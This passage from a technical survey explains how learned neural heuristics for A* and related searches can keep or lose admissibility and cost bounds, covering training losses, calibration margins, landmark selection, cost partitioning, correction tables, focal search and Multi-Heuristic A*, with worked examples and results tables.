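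The factor w in weighted A* has the same problem, because the proof in *Faster Than Weighted A\**, like the one in the first section, assumes that h is admissible. Suppose the step from B to the goal in the four-state graph costs 8 instead of 3, and h(A) is 5. With w = 2, A has priority 1 + 2·5 = 11. The search expands B first, reaches the goal at cost 10 and stops, although 2·C* is only 8. If h can be as high as v·h*, the guaranteed factor is w·v, and for a neural network v is usually unknown. Setting w = 1.5 then changes the balance between speed and quality but gives no known limit on the cost.

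Agostinelli and colleagues described DeepCubeA in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* (2019). They trained its network on scrambled cubes, with a target of one move plus the network's own lowest estimate among the neighbouring states. The training penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, which regularly produces overestimates, according to *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*. DeepCubeA solved every test cube and found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them. Some of the longer solutions may have resulted from its weighted search, which favoured speed over solution length, rather than from overestimates. DeepCubeA's output did not indicate which solutions were shortest, so the researchers had to compare them with the results of an optimal solver.

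### Penalising overestimates during training

Futuhi and Sturtevant penalized overestimates more than underestimates when training networks to reproduce pattern databases for Rubik's Cube. A network whose estimates never exceed the database entries is admissible for the whole cube.

Every move costs 1, so they treat each possible distance k as a class. The network assigns a probability p_k to each class, and the heuristic is the most probable one. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_d, where d is the correct distance. It depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it treats an estimate one too high and one too low alike. Their loss, cross-entropy admissibility (CEA), is

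−log( Σ (k/d)^β · p_k ) − η·log p_d, where k runs from 1 to d.

The sum in the first term counts probability on the correct distance fully, probability on shorter distances partially, and probability on longer distances not at all. Suppose d = 8 and β = 1, and the network puts 60% on 8. If the other 40% is on 7, the sum is 0.6 + 0.4·⅞ = 0.95, and the first term is 0.05. If the other 40% is on 9, the sum is 0.6 and the first term is 0.51. Ordinary cross-entropy is 0.51 in both cases.

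A smaller β gives more credit to low estimates, which makes the heuristic safer but less informative. The second term is ordinary cross-entropy with a small weight η, which pushes the network towards the exact distance. Futuhi and Sturtevant start with β = 1 and η = 0.1 and lower both whenever progress stalls, with η at 0.01 or 0.001 in the final settings.

The loss is smallest when the network gives probability 1 to the correct distance of every state. But it is an average over training states, so a low loss does not rule out a few overestimates. The table compares its results with those of ordinary cross-entropy and of a classical compressed database, which groups entries and stores the lowest value in each group. Futuhi and Sturtevant report overestimates as rates, converted here to approximate numbers of states.

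| Database | Entries | Average h: full table | Average h: CEA | Average h: compressed table | Overestimates: cross-entropy | Overestimates: CEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | 88,179,840 | 8.76 | 8.76 | 6.84 | 176,000 | 26 |
| 7 edges | 510,935,040 | 8.51 | 7.45 | 6.83 | 7.2 million | 10,200 |
| 6 edges | 42,577,920 | 7.65 | 6.92 | 6.68 | 3.8 million | 3,800 |
| 6 edges minus 4 edges | 42,577,920 | 1.90 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 6.4 million | 130 |

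In the last row, the network learns only the difference between the six-edge table and a smaller four-edge table that the program stores exactly. This makes the training data more evenly spread than the six-edge entries, more than 86% of which are 7 or 8.

The corner network gave the best result. It takes 1.89 MB, compared with 44 MB for the full table, and matches the full table's average. In search, it generated fewer than half as many nodes as a compressed table of the same size. A 0.86 MB network did almost as well, but a 0.24 MB network overestimated about one entry in a thousand.

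Futuhi and Sturtevant call the corner heuristic fully admissible, but their reported overestimation rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to about 26 overestimated entries. Their conclusion also gives a rate below 10⁻⁶, which only the corner network achieves. The other rates are 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the difference table, 2 × 10⁻⁵ for seven edges and 9 × 10⁻⁵ for six.

Each corner entry stands for about 490 billion states of the full cube, so 26 entries cover about 10¹³ states. An estimate slightly above the table entry is probably still admissible for most of those states, because a typical cube is about 18 moves from solved and the average corner entry is below 9. The risk is greatest for states whose true distance equals the table entry. Korf's heuristic takes the largest of three entries, so if networks replaced his tables, an overestimate by any one of them could make the heuristic inadmissible.

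With a table this small, a program can check every entry and store corrections for the wrong ones. This restores the guarantee, but the guarantee then depends on the check and the corrections, and it applies only to the network as it runs during the search. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained with 32-bit numbers and searched with 16-bit ones. They rejected 8-bit numbers because accuracy fell too much.

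### Subtracting a safety margin

When no complete table of distances exists, one can measure the network's overestimates on a sample and subtract the largest from every output. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, from June 2026, combines this with two earlier safeguards. The training target for a state is the lowest value of step cost plus estimate among its successors, minus 0.1, or a simple admissible heuristic h₀ if that is larger. The loss multiplies the squared error by 100 whenever the network's output exceeds its target.

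If training started from h₀ and matched every target exactly, the estimates would stay admissible by induction. Real networks start from random weights and match their targets only approximately, so the method subtracts a margin δ from their estimates. Any δ at least as large as the network's largest overestimate over all states would make the heuristic admissible.

The true distances are unknown, however, so the method uses the number of random moves in each scramble instead. It sets δ to the largest amount by which the network's estimate exceeds that number on 10,000 scrambles. This can make δ too small, although the paper describes it as conservative, because some moves in a scramble cancel out and the true distance can be shorter than the scramble. Suppose a 10-move scramble leaves the puzzle 4 moves from solved and the network's estimate is 7. The estimate is 3 too high, but it does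 not raise δ because it is below 10.

In the main tests, the calibrated heuristic produced no overestimates and only optimal solutions. For the 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube, though, the paper checked admissibility against scramble length, which has the same weakness. With a limit of 1,000 nodes, the heuristic solved 58% of these cubes, compared with 2% for a search with h = 0 and 74% for a network trained with ordinary squared error. Results on this puzzle were identical with and without the margin.

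The puzzle 3 × 3 Lights Out, in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours, has only 512 states, so both heuristics could be checked on all of them. The calibrated heuristic overestimated none. The network trained with squared error overestimated 69 (13.48%), although it had shown no overestimates on test scrambles. The test may have missed these states partly because random scrambles seldom reach the positions that need the most presses.

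A network can pass a test against exact distances and still overestimate many states. If it makes no overestimates on 10,000 independent samples, one can be 95% confident that it overestimates fewer than about 3 in 10,000 states drawn in the same way. For uniform samples of the full Rubik's Cube, that limit still allows up to about 10¹⁶ overestimated states.

### Training with a known lower bound

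An admissible heuristic can also help train a more accurate one. In *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics*, Núñez-Molina, Asai and colleagues (2023) argue against training a network to copy a heuristic that is already quick to compute, because the copy is noisy and no longer admissible. They train on optimal costs instead, and use the admissible heuristic LM-cut as a lower bound.

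Squared-error training implicitly treats the true cost as normally distributed around the prediction, which gives some probability to values below the known lower bound. Núñez-Molina and colleagues cut off that part of the distribution and use the mean of the rest as the heuristic. On Gripper, a planning problem about carrying balls between rooms, the mean squared error of one type of network was 68.1 with ordinary training. It fell to 13.4 when they raised every output below the lower bound, LM-cut, to that bound, and to 5.7 when they trained with the truncated distribution.

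Using LM-cut as a lower limit makes the network's estimates more accurate but not admissible. If LM-cut gives 10 and the network gives 14, the true cost may be 12 or 16, and the LM-cut value is consistent with both. Núñez-Molina and colleagues accept this and use their heuristics in greedy search, which does not guarantee anything about solution cost. With at most 10,000 evaluations per problem, their best method solved 88% of Blocksworld problems, compared with 13% for a standard hand-designed heuristic and 84% for a similar network without the lower limit.

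### Heuristics that are probably admissible

Ernandes and Gori proposed a weaker requirement than admissibility in *Likely-Admissible and Sub-Symbolic Heuristics* (2004). A heuristic is likely-admissible if, for each state, it has probability α of not overestimating. Only overestimates on an optimal path can make A* suboptimal, so they put the probability of an optimal solution at α^N or more, where N is the length of that path. For a 50-move path, this bound is about 61% with α = 0.99 and about 95% with α = 0.999.

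Multiplying the probabilities treats errors at different states as independent. Neighbouring states are similar inputs to a network, so its errors on them tend to occur together, which usually makes a path with no errors more likely than the formula gives. Without any assumption about dependence, the probability of a path with no errors is guaranteed only to be at least 1 − N(1 − α), which is 50% in the first example.

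A trained network either overestimates the cost from a given state or does not, so any probability of overestimation also needs a stated source of randomness. *Utilising Uncertainty for Efficient Learning of Likely-Admissible Heuristics* (Marom and Rosman, 2020) uses the model's own uncertainty about the true cost. The network outputs a mean and a variance, and the heuristic is a value that the true cost exceeds with probability α under that distribution. With a normal distribution and α = 0.95, this is the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations.

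The guarantee then depends on the network estimating its own uncertainty correctly and on training with optimal solutions, which take a lot of computation to find. Marom and Rosman instead train on solutions that their own search finds, which may not be optimal, and they acknowledge that the result is not formally likely-admissible. To save time, they also replace part of the uncertainty estimate with a constant, which lowers the actual probability below the chosen α. On the 15-puzzle, their method found optimal solutions about as often as earlier methods trained on optimal solutions.

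Stern, Felner and Holte give a probability for the whole search in *Probably Approximately Correct Heuristic Search* (2011). For start states drawn from a fixed distribution, the solution should cost at most (1 + ε)·C* with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the accepted chance of failure. The search keeps improving its best solution until the estimated probability that it meets this cost bound is at least 1 − δ. The estimate is based on the ratio h*/h in a sample of start states whose optimal costs are known.

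Suppose h is 40 at the start, the best solution so far costs 50, and ε = 0.1. The solution is good enough if C* is at least 50/1.1 ≈ 45.5, so C*/h must be at least 1.14 at the start. If 97% of the sampled start states reach that ratio, the search can stop with δ = 0.05. Errors at later states do not affect this calculation, because it uses h only at the start. But it requires optimal solutions for the sample, and a new start state must come from the same distribution. For an unusual kind of start state, the failure rate may be much higher than δ.

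### How many training problems are enough

Another kind of guarantee concerns average performance. Sakaue and Oki consider a graph with n states and a fixed goal. The start state and step costs vary between problems according to an unknown distribution. They ask how many training problems are needed for every possible heuristic to have nearly the same average performance on those problems as on new ones.

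The answer depends on the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible a set of heuristics is. It is the largest number of problems for which one can set a target cost for each problem and then find a heuristic for every possible combination of hits and misses. A very flexible set can fit the training problems by chance. If performance lies between 0 and H, and D is the pseudo-dimension, then on the order of

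(H²/ε²)·(D·log(H/ε) + log(1/δ))

training problems are enough for the two averages to differ by at most ε, with probability 1 − δ.

For greedy search, D is easy to bound because only the order of the estimates matters, and n states have n! possible orders. Each of the 2^N combinations of hits and misses on N problems needs a different order, so 2^N can be at most n!, which makes D at most about n·log n. For A*, the path costs matter too, and the bound rises to about n²·log n. It drops to n·log n if step costs are whole numbers of moderate size. Sakaue and Oki also prove that D is at least proportional to n for both algorithms.

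These numbers are too large to be useful for puzzles. For greedy search on the 512 states of Lights Out, the counting argument gives D ≤ 3,875. With H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula requires about 39 million training problems, even without the constants and logarithms. The puzzle has only 511 unsolved starting positions. The theory fits road networks better because the map stays the same while travel times change.

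Sakaue and Oki bound the average extra cost of A* solutions by using the total inconsistency along an optimal path in place of the extra cost itself, which reduces the n² in the error term to n. Futuhi and Sturtevant do the same with the largest overestimate. They also derive a bound for neural networks that depends mainly on the numbers of weights and layers instead of n. Their corner network has over 900,000 weights. The required sample size scales with the number of weights times the number of layers times H²/ε², so it soon exceeds the 88 million entries in the table.

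Even with enough data, such a guarantee covers only the average. An average excess of 0.01 moves could mean that one solution in 100 is one move too long, or that one in 10,000 is 100 moves too long.

### Error rates per state and per search

In most experiments, researchers report the share of states that a network overestimates. This can be far higher or lower than the share of searches that return a suboptimal path.

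In the June 2026 experiments, the network trained with squared error overestimated 34% of the 8-puzzle test states, but the solutions found with it were no longer than optimal. On the 2 × 2 cube, it overestimated 24% of the test states, and solutions were 0.03% longer than optimal on average. An overestimate does no harm if it is off the optimal path, or if it is too small to put another solution ahead. For example, adding 100 to the estimate of every state, including the goal, would make every estimate too high, but A* would expand the same states in the same order because it only compares priorities.

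A tiny error rate can also affect many searches. Every solution to Rubik's Cube passes through one of the 18 states that are one move from solved. If a network overestimated 17 of these and no other state, its error rate would be 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, but most optimal paths would pass through an overestimated state. A* would lose its optimality guarantee on most problems, although many of its answers might still be optimal.

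The search also affects which errors matter, because it favours states that the network underestimates and delays those it overestimates. The states it visits can therefore differ from the random scrambles in a test set. A direct test is to run complete searches on new problems and compare the solution costs with the known optimal costs. If 300 independent searches all return optimal solutions, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of searches from the same distribution would fail to do so.

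## Heuristics that cannot overestimate, whatever they learn

Some learned heuristics can never overestimate because the learned part is restricted in what it can output, whereas special training losses such as CEA only make overestimates rarer. A program first computes a family of proven lower bounds on h*, the optimal remaining cost. The learned part then only chooses among these bounds or combines them in a way that also cannot exceed h*.

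Let θ stand for all the numbers that training adjusts, and h_θ for the resulting heuristic. The guarantee is that

h_θ(s) ≤ h*(s) for every state s and every value of θ.

A heuristic built so that it cannot overestimate is admissible before training starts, after training on the wrong data, and when training stops too early. Bad training only makes its estimates too low, which lengthens the search but leaves the solution optimal. By contrast, a loss that penalises overestimates makes admissibility likely only if training succeeds, and the trained network still needs testing.

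*AAC*, a 2026 paper on learned heuristics for route planning, tests the guarantee by stopping training early. On the road network of Modena, the heuristic did not overestimate on any test query after 1, 5, 10, 50 or 200 rounds of training. A* already expanded 84.9% fewer states than Dijkstra's algorithm after one round, and 87.1% fewer after 200.

### Landmark bounds

AAC, the system in that paper, learns which landmarks to use. A landmark is a point on the map whose distances to all other points a program has computed in advance. Write d(a,b) for the length of the shortest route from a to b. If every road runs both ways, the triangle inequality gives, for a landmark L, a current position u and a destination t,

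d(L,t) ≤ d(L,u) + d(u,t) and d(L,u) ≤ d(L,t) + d(u,t).

Rearranging both inequalities gives |d(L,u) − d(L,t)| ≤ d(u,t). For example, if the landmark is 80 km from the destination and 50 km from the current position, at least 30 km remain. With one-way streets, the distances to and from a landmark differ, and the same argument gives a separate bound for each direction.

The largest of several lower bounds is still a lower bound, so every set of landmarks gives an admissible heuristic. But each landmark takes up memory for every point on the map, so a planner can keep only a few. The usual method, farthest-point selection, repeatedly adds the point farthest from the landmarks chosen so far. This spreads landmarks across the map but does not account for which trips people make. AAC starts with a larger pool of landmarks and looks for the subset with the highest average bound on 3,200 sample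 trips.

Gradient-based training needs choices that can change gradually, so during training AAC also allows mixtures of landmarks. Let b₁, …, b_K be the bounds from K landmarks, with weights w₁, …, w_K that are non-negative and add up to 1. Then

w₁b₁ + … + w_K·b_K ≤ the largest b_k ≤ d(u,t).

For instance, bounds of 30 km and 10 km with weights 0.8 and 0.2 give a combined bound of 26 km. The paper also proves that the average bound from the best mixtures is no higher than that from the best selection of individual landmarks, so the finished heuristic doesn't use mixtures.

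Without the limit on the weights, the heuristic can overestimate. For example, if the shortest routes from all the landmarks to t pass through u, every bound equals the true distance, so weights that add up to 1.1 give an estimate 10% too high. Some standard methods for selecting m items produce weights that add up to m. When the experiments used such weights as a single mixture, the estimate reached 12.18 times the true distance. Rounding the weights to a plain selection of landmarks made the heuristic admissible again.

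The main experiment tested 19 combinations of graph and memory limit, using six road networks and two artificial graphs, on 500 new trips each. AAC expanded 1.9% to 22.7% fewer states than farthest-point selection with the same memory. The largest reduction was in Manhattan, from an average of 949 expansions to 734.

Greedy selection, a much simpler method, did even better there, with 708. It adds one landmark at a time, always choosing the one that raises the average bound most. It beat farthest-point selection in all 19 cases, lost to AAC in only 4 and tied with it in one. Most of the benefit therefore comes from fitting the landmarks to the trips, which does not require AAC's more elaborate optimisation. On the training trips, greedy selection came within 0.5% of the best possible average wherever an exact solver could determine it, so there was little room for improvement.

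A higher average bound does not always mean less search. In Manhattan with half the memory, AAC's average bound on the test trips was 0.1% higher than greedy selection's, but A* needed 1,295 expansions with AAC and 1,139 with greedy selection. This can happen because the average includes only the bound at the start of each trip, while A* uses the bound at every point it reaches.

A second training method in the paper sends gradients through randomly sampled selections. In a comparison that counted memory differently, it expanded more states than farthest-point selection in all 19 cases. Training did not find the farthest-point landmarks even though they were in the pool, but the resulting heuristics were still admissible.

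### Splitting the cost of an action

Landmark distances require a map small enough that a number can be stored for every point. Planning problems usually have too many states for this, so planners use abstractions, which, like pattern databases, keep only a few features of each state. Adding the estimates from several abstractions may count the same action more than once, as with Korf's tables for Rubik's Cube.

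Cost partitioning keeps the sum of the abstractions' estimates from exceeding the true cost by dividing the cost of each action among the abstractions. Suppose a van can deliver two parcels to the same depot in one drive of cost 10, and loading is free. One abstraction tracks the van and the first parcel, and the other tracks the van and the second. Each needs the drive, so at full cost their estimates add up to 20, although the true cost is 10. If the drive costs 8 in the first abstraction and 2 in the second, the sum is 10.

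In 2026, Barral, Cappart and colleagues, in *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning*, trained a neural network to choose the split. For each action, the network gives every abstraction a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into shares. With two abstractions and scores S₁ and S₂, the shares are

α₁ = e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂) and α₂ = e^S₂ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂).

Both shares are positive and add up to 1, whatever the scores. Scores of 1.39 and 0 give the shares of 0.8 and 0.2 in the example. If the second parcel is already at the depot, its abstraction no longer needs the drive, and the same split gives 8 + 0 = 8. This estimate is admissible but lower than the true cost. A better network would give almost all of the drive's cost to the first abstraction in that state.

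The general proof takes an optimal plan from a state s. Its actions also reach the goal in each abstraction, because an abstraction only drops conditions. Each abstraction's estimate is therefore at most the sum of its shares of those actions' costs. Across all abstractions, these shares add up to the plan's full cost, h*(s), so the sum of the estimates cannot exceed h*(s). The proof treats each state separately, so the network can split costs differently at every state. Such changes can make the heuristic inconsistent, so A* must be able to reopen states.

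Barral and colleagues trained one network for each type of planning problem, using 25 to 40 small problems per type. The training targets were the best possible splits. A linear program can compute these, but it is usually too slow to run at every state of a search. They then tested the networks on 348 problems from planning competitions, with 30 minutes for each. The table gives the number solved, with a separate column for Miconic, a problem about lifts and passengers, because most of the difference arises there.

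| How the planner splits costs | Miconic (150) | Other five types (198) | Total (348) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated: each abstraction takes only what its estimate needs | 146 | 139 | 285 |
| Greedy: one abstraction takes the action's whole cost | 70 | 128 | 198 |
| Optimal: a linear program at every state | 50 | 107 | 157 |
| Learned, best version | 40 | 97 | 137 |

The learned heuristic solved fewer than half as many problems as the best classical method, mainly because each estimate takes so long to compute. The network's predictions took only 3.42% of the evaluation time on average. Most of the rest was spent preparing its input and computing the abstraction estimates, which ran on a CPU while the network ran on a GPU. A faster network alone would therefore help little. On problems that both the learned heuristic and the saturated method solved, the learned heuristic needed fewer expansions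 on 53 and more on 35.

The network's description of a state also left out facts that never change during a problem, such as which floor is above which. Barral and colleagues think this partly explains the weak results on Miconic and on Logistics, a problem about transporting packages. These were the two types on which the learned method solved clearly fewer problems than the linear program.

### Checking every state of an abstraction

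A network with unrestricted outputs can also be admissible if a program checks every output and corrects the overestimates. In *Compressing Pattern Databases with Learning* (2008), Samadi, Siabani and colleagues did this for the 15-puzzle. They trained a network to reproduce a pattern database, then compared its output with every entry. Wherever the network overestimated, they stored the correct value in a second table, which the search checks before using the network.

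At first, this correction table needed 8% of the original entries and took up most of the remaining memory. To shrink it, they first used a decision tree to identify patterns for which smaller databases already gave the right value, about 58% of the total, so the network only had to learn the others. They then divided the patterns into groups and trained a separate network for each. The results are averages over 100 standard puzzles.

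| Heuristic | Entries corrected | Memory (MB) | Nodes generated (millions) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original databases | – | 11.00 | 6.3 | 2.39 |
| One network per database | 8% | 1.30 | 11.7 | 10.44 |
| With decision tree | 4% | 0.84 | 9.6 | 5.42 |
| With separate groups | 2% | 0.50 | 7.3 | 4.62 |

The final version used 22 times less memory than the original but took nearly twice as long. Its guarantee comes from the complete check, which is possible because the abstraction has far fewer states than the puzzle. A similar check of the full 15-puzzle would require the exact distances of about 10 trillion states, which would make the heuristic unnecessary.

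*Optimal Search with Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) does not use the correction table. Its network gives a probability for each possible distance. The method adds up these probabilities from the shortest distance upwards and takes the distance at which the total reaches a threshold q, rather than the most probable distance. Lowering q lowers the estimates. A program checks every entry in the database and finds the largest q that causes no overestimates. Such a q always exists, because q = 0 makes every estimate 0.

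One badly learned state can lower the estimates for many others. In an example from the sliding-tile puzzle, the database gives 9 for one state and 1 for another, not counting the part of the distance that a simple formula supplies. The network assigns more than 99% probability to 9 for the first state, which is correct, and to 2 for the second, which is too high. It assigns the second state's correct value of 1 a probability of only 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. Setting q that low corrects the second estimate but lowers the first from 9 to 7.

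Their other method trains a second network on the states that the first overestimates, and uses the lower of the two outputs. Adding a network never raises an estimate, so it cannot create new overestimates. Two networks were enough to eliminate overestimates even for a database with 500 million entries, but only the complete check could confirm this.

On the 15-puzzle, the paired networks needed about 110,000 expansions, compared with 857,000 for a conventionally compressed database of similar size. Both took about three seconds, although the networks used a graphics processor. The uncompressed database, about 100 times larger, took 0.03 seconds.

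### Which learned heuristic was the first?

Samadi and colleagues had a neural heuristic with guaranteed admissibility 18 years before Barral and colleagues, and Li and colleagues had two more in 2022. Barral and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first machine-learned heuristic with this guarantee, but that claim is wrong as stated.

Those guarantees come from checking the network afterwards, whereas cost partitioning needs no check. *When Optimal is Just Not Good Enough* (Karpas, Katz and Markovitch, 2011) had already used learning to choose among admissible cost partitions. For each planning problem, the program samples states by random walks, groups similar ones together and computes the best partition for one representative of each group. During the search, it uses either the partition of the most similar representative or the highest estimate from all the partitions.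 Every partition is admissible, so a poor grouping cannot cause an overestimate.

The method assumes that a split that is good for one state is also good for nearby states. Karpas and colleagues tested this by measuring how much accuracy is lost when a split chosen for one state is used for another. They found a statistically significant relationship between this loss and the distance between the two states in more than 80% of the problems tested.

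Their program learns from scratch on each new problem, so it learns less than the network of Barral and colleagues, which applies what it learned from small problems to larger ones. It may well be true, as a narrower claim, that the Barral network was the first neural network to produce a new cost partition for every state with admissibility built into its output.

### NEAR and the direction of the error

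NEAR (neural admissible relaxation) looks similar but depends on successful training. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (Shah, Zhan et al., 2020) uses it to search for short, readable programs that classify data. One such program uses the tracked positions of two mice to detect whether they are sniffing each other. Each state in the search is a program with gaps, and each step fills a gap or divides it into smaller ones. The cost of a finished program is its complexity plus its error rate.

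To estimate the remaining cost, NEAR fills the gaps in an unfinished program with neural networks, trains them, and uses their error rate as h. If the networks are flexible enough to imitate any code that might fill the gaps, the lowest error they can reach should be no higher than that of the best finished program.

Shah and colleagues allow for imperfections by requiring only ε-admissibility, which means h(s) ≤ h*(s) + ε for every state. A* then returns a program that costs at most C* + ε, as it does with any heuristic that overestimates by at most ε. This bound assumes that the networks are flexible enough to imitate every possible completion closely, that training comes close to the lowest error they can reach, and that the data sample is large enough for measured errors to be close to true ones. The last assumption holds only with high probability.

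The second assumption is the hardest to justify. Suppose the best way to finish a program adds 0.02 in complexity and leaves an error rate of 0.10, so h* is 0.12. Suppose also that the networks can reach an error rate of 0.08. If training finds it, h is 0.08, which does not overestimate h*. If training gets stuck at 0.30, h is too high by 0.18, and A* may postpone the better program and return a different one with a total cost of 0.25.

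Bad training can make NEAR overestimate, because its estimate is meant to be the minimum of a training error and any value above that minimum may be too high. In cost partitioning, every split gives a valid lower bound and training searches for a high one, so stopping early only leaves the bound lower than it could be.

Nobody can compute NEAR's ε for a particular run, because that requires knowing the lowest error the networks could have reached. Li and colleagues object that a high-probability guarantee is not good enough for A*. It may be good enough for finding useful programs, since a slightly worse program can still work well. The mouse program was 87% accurate, compared with 89% for a neural network trained on the same task. The network's lower error is consistent with NEAR's reasoning, but one result cannot confirm that reasoning for every unfinished program in the search.

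### Rounding errors and wrong maps

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Near 10 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1 apart, so a stored landmark distance of that size can be off by up to 0.5, and the difference between two such distances can be too high by about 1. AAC therefore subtracts twice the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers at the size of the largest stored distance. The heuristic stays admissible but can become inconsistent because rounding errors differ between neighbouring points, so A* again needs to reopen states.

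The allowance covers errors from storing and subtracting exact distances, but not errors that build up while a program computes them. The researchers separately checked each route's length against the result of Dijkstra's algorithm, and all 6,000 stored results for the four largest road networks matched.

Rounding matters for the other methods too. The softmax shares of an action's cost may add up to slightly more than 1, but if all costs are whole numbers, this overestimate cannot change the cost of the answer. Li and colleagues use thresholds that can be as small as 10⁻¹⁸, which are safe only if the network produces exactly the same outputs during the search as during the check. They rely on the network's computations being deterministic, but new hardware or a different batch size could change the outputs.

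Stored distances can also become outdated. Traffic jams only lengthen journeys, so the old lower bounds remain valid, but a new bridge may shorten a journey to below its old bound. The same problem arises when a network predicts the map. One experiment combined AAC with a network that estimated travel costs from pictures of terrain in the video game Warcraft. The heuristic was admissible for the predicted costs, so A* found the best route on the predicted map, but that route was also the best on the real map in only 87.0% of cases.

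### No stronger than the available bounds

A heuristic that only selects from a family of bounds can never exceed the best bound in that family. For example, if every landmark is equally far from u and t, all the bounds are 0, however far apart u and t are, and training cannot change this. A larger pool of landmarks can help. When AAC chose from four times as many candidates without storing more landmarks, its average saving over farthest-point selection rose by between 0.5 and 8.1 percentage points on all five graphs tested. However, the extra candidates lengthen preprocessing and did not help in every case.

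A learned cost partitioning can at best match the estimates of the optimal one, so its potential advantage is producing similar estimates in less time. Barral and colleagues used abstractions that each track at most two variables, so even the optimal partitioning misses any difficulty that arises only from three or more variables together. Search with their network expanded fewer states than search with the optimal method on only 2 problems, and more on 61.

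A compressed pattern database can be no more accurate than the original. The estimates in Korf's tables are on average only about half the real distance, and a network that reproduced them perfectly would do no better. An unrestricted network can learn estimates much closer to the real distance, but some of them may be too high.

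## Cost bounds from a trusted heuristic beside a learned one

A search can combine an admissible heuristic with an unrestricted network. The admissible heuristic, even a weak one, gives a lower bound on the cost of any solution, while the search uses the network to choose which state to expand next. The solution's cost then has a proven limit that does not depend on what the network has learned.

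### Focal search

Pearl and Kim introduced the basic method, focal search, in *Studies in Semi-Admissible Heuristics* (1982). It sorts OPEN by f = g + h, where h is admissible. Let f_min be the lowest f on OPEN. The search may expand any state whose f is at most w times that value:

FOCAL = {s on OPEN : f(s) ≤ w·f_min}.

A second function, the guide, scores each state in FOCAL, and the search expands the state with the lowest score. It stops when it selects a goal. Whenever f_min rises, the threshold w·f_min rises too, and more states become eligible for FOCAL.

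The proof of the cost bound reuses the lemma from the first section. OPEN always contains a state n on a cheapest path with f(n) ≤ C*, provided the search reopens a state when it finds a cheaper path to it. This holds for any order of expansion. Since f_min is the lowest f on OPEN, f_min ≤ f(n) ≤ C*. A goal's f equals its cost C, because h is 0 there, and the search can only select a goal that is in FOCAL. Therefore

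C ≤ w·f_min ≤ w·C*.

This argument does not depend on the guide, so the solution costs at most w·C* whether the guide is a well-trained network, a broken one or a random number generator.

On the four-state graph, the trusted values are h(A) = 3 and h(B) = 2, so A and B both have f = 4. Suppose a guide ranks the goal first, B second and A last. The search expands S and then B, which gives a path to the goal with cost 5. A is still on OPEN, so f_min is still 4. With w = 1.25, the threshold is 5, so the goal is eligible and the search returns the path of cost 5. With w = 1.2, the threshold is 4.8, so A is the only eligible state. The search must expand A despite its low rank, and then returns the path of cost 4.

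The threshold also prevents a bad guide from keeping the search away from a goal forever. Every state that focal search expands has f, and therefore g, no higher than w·C*. Under the first section's conditions for infinite graphs, only finitely many paths have g that low, so focal search is complete even on graphs where greedy search with the same guide would never finish.

When the search ends, the returned solution costs at most C/f_min times the optimum, and this factor is often smaller than w. With w = 2, the search on the four-state graph also returns the path of cost 5, but because f_min = 4, that path costs at most 1.25 times the optimum. *Accelerating Focal Search in Multi-Agent Path Finding with Tighter Lower Bounds* (2025) describes focal search as returning both the solution and the lower bound f_min.

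These cost bounds all require the trusted heuristic to be admissible. A learned heuristic can be used if its design rules out overestimates. A nearly admissible network, like most of those Futuhi and Sturtevant trained, weakens the bound to w·(C* + e), where e is the network's largest overestimate on an optimal path.

### Multi-Heuristic A*

Focal search can take a very long time because the guide may lead it to states by suboptimal paths, and it must reopen those states when it finds better paths. *Revisiting Bounded-Suboptimal Safe Interval Path Planning* (2020) notes that with unlimited re-expansions, the running time may be exponential in the number of states.

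Multi-Heuristic A* avoids this. Aine, Swaminathan and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Heuristic A\**, combine one consistent heuristic, h₀, with any number of guides h₁, …, h_n, which need not meet any condition. Each has its own queue. The queue for h₀, called the anchor, sorts states by g + w₁·h₀, and the queue for guide i sorts them by g + w₁·h_i. The search takes the guides in turn and applies a test before each expansion:

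lowest priority in queue i ≤ w₂ · lowest priority in the anchor.

If the test succeeds, the search expands the first state in queue i. Otherwise it expands the first state in the anchor.

The lowest priority in the anchor is at most w₁·C*, as in weighted A*. A queue that passes the test therefore has a lowest priority of at most w₁·w₂·C*. The search returns a solution only if the solution's cost is at most the lowest priority in the current queue, so the solution costs at most w₁·w₂·C*.

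In the simpler version, each queue keeps its own record of paths, and the search may expand a state up to n + 1 times. In the shared version, all queues use the best path that any of them has found, so a state needs at most two expansions, one from a guide's queue and one from the anchor. The anchor's expansion can correct a state that a guide reached by a suboptimal path. Because h₀ is consistent, one correction is enough to preserve the bound.

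Aine and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot reaching for objects in simulated kitchens, with hand-written heuristics, a cost factor of 50 and a 60-second limit. The shared version solved 81% of the tasks, and weighted A* solved 31%. A greedy search with several heuristics solved 76%, but its solutions cost 1.57 times as much on average as the shared version's.

A search can start with a large factor such as 50 and reduce it later. *A-MHA\** (Natarajan, Saleem and colleagues, 2025; written in 2019) lowers w₁ and w₂ after each solution and continues from the existing search tree. On sliding-tile puzzles with 63 tiles, it found its first solution after 9.7 seconds on average, with a proven factor of 25, and reached a factor of 4 after about 40 seconds. Each round still expands a state at most twice.

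### Why the guide's scale can matter

Multi-Heuristic A* adds the guide's value to g, so the guide must use roughly the same scale as the path costs. Suppose a guide on the four-state graph gives A the value 1,000 and B the value 500. It ranks B ahead of A, like the guide in the focal search example, but with w₁ = 1 the lowest priority in its queue is 502. The lowest priority in the anchor queue is 4, so with w₂ = 1.25 the test fails because 502 is greater than 1.25 × 4 = 5. The search therefore uses only the anchor queue to choose between A and B, and the guide has no effect.

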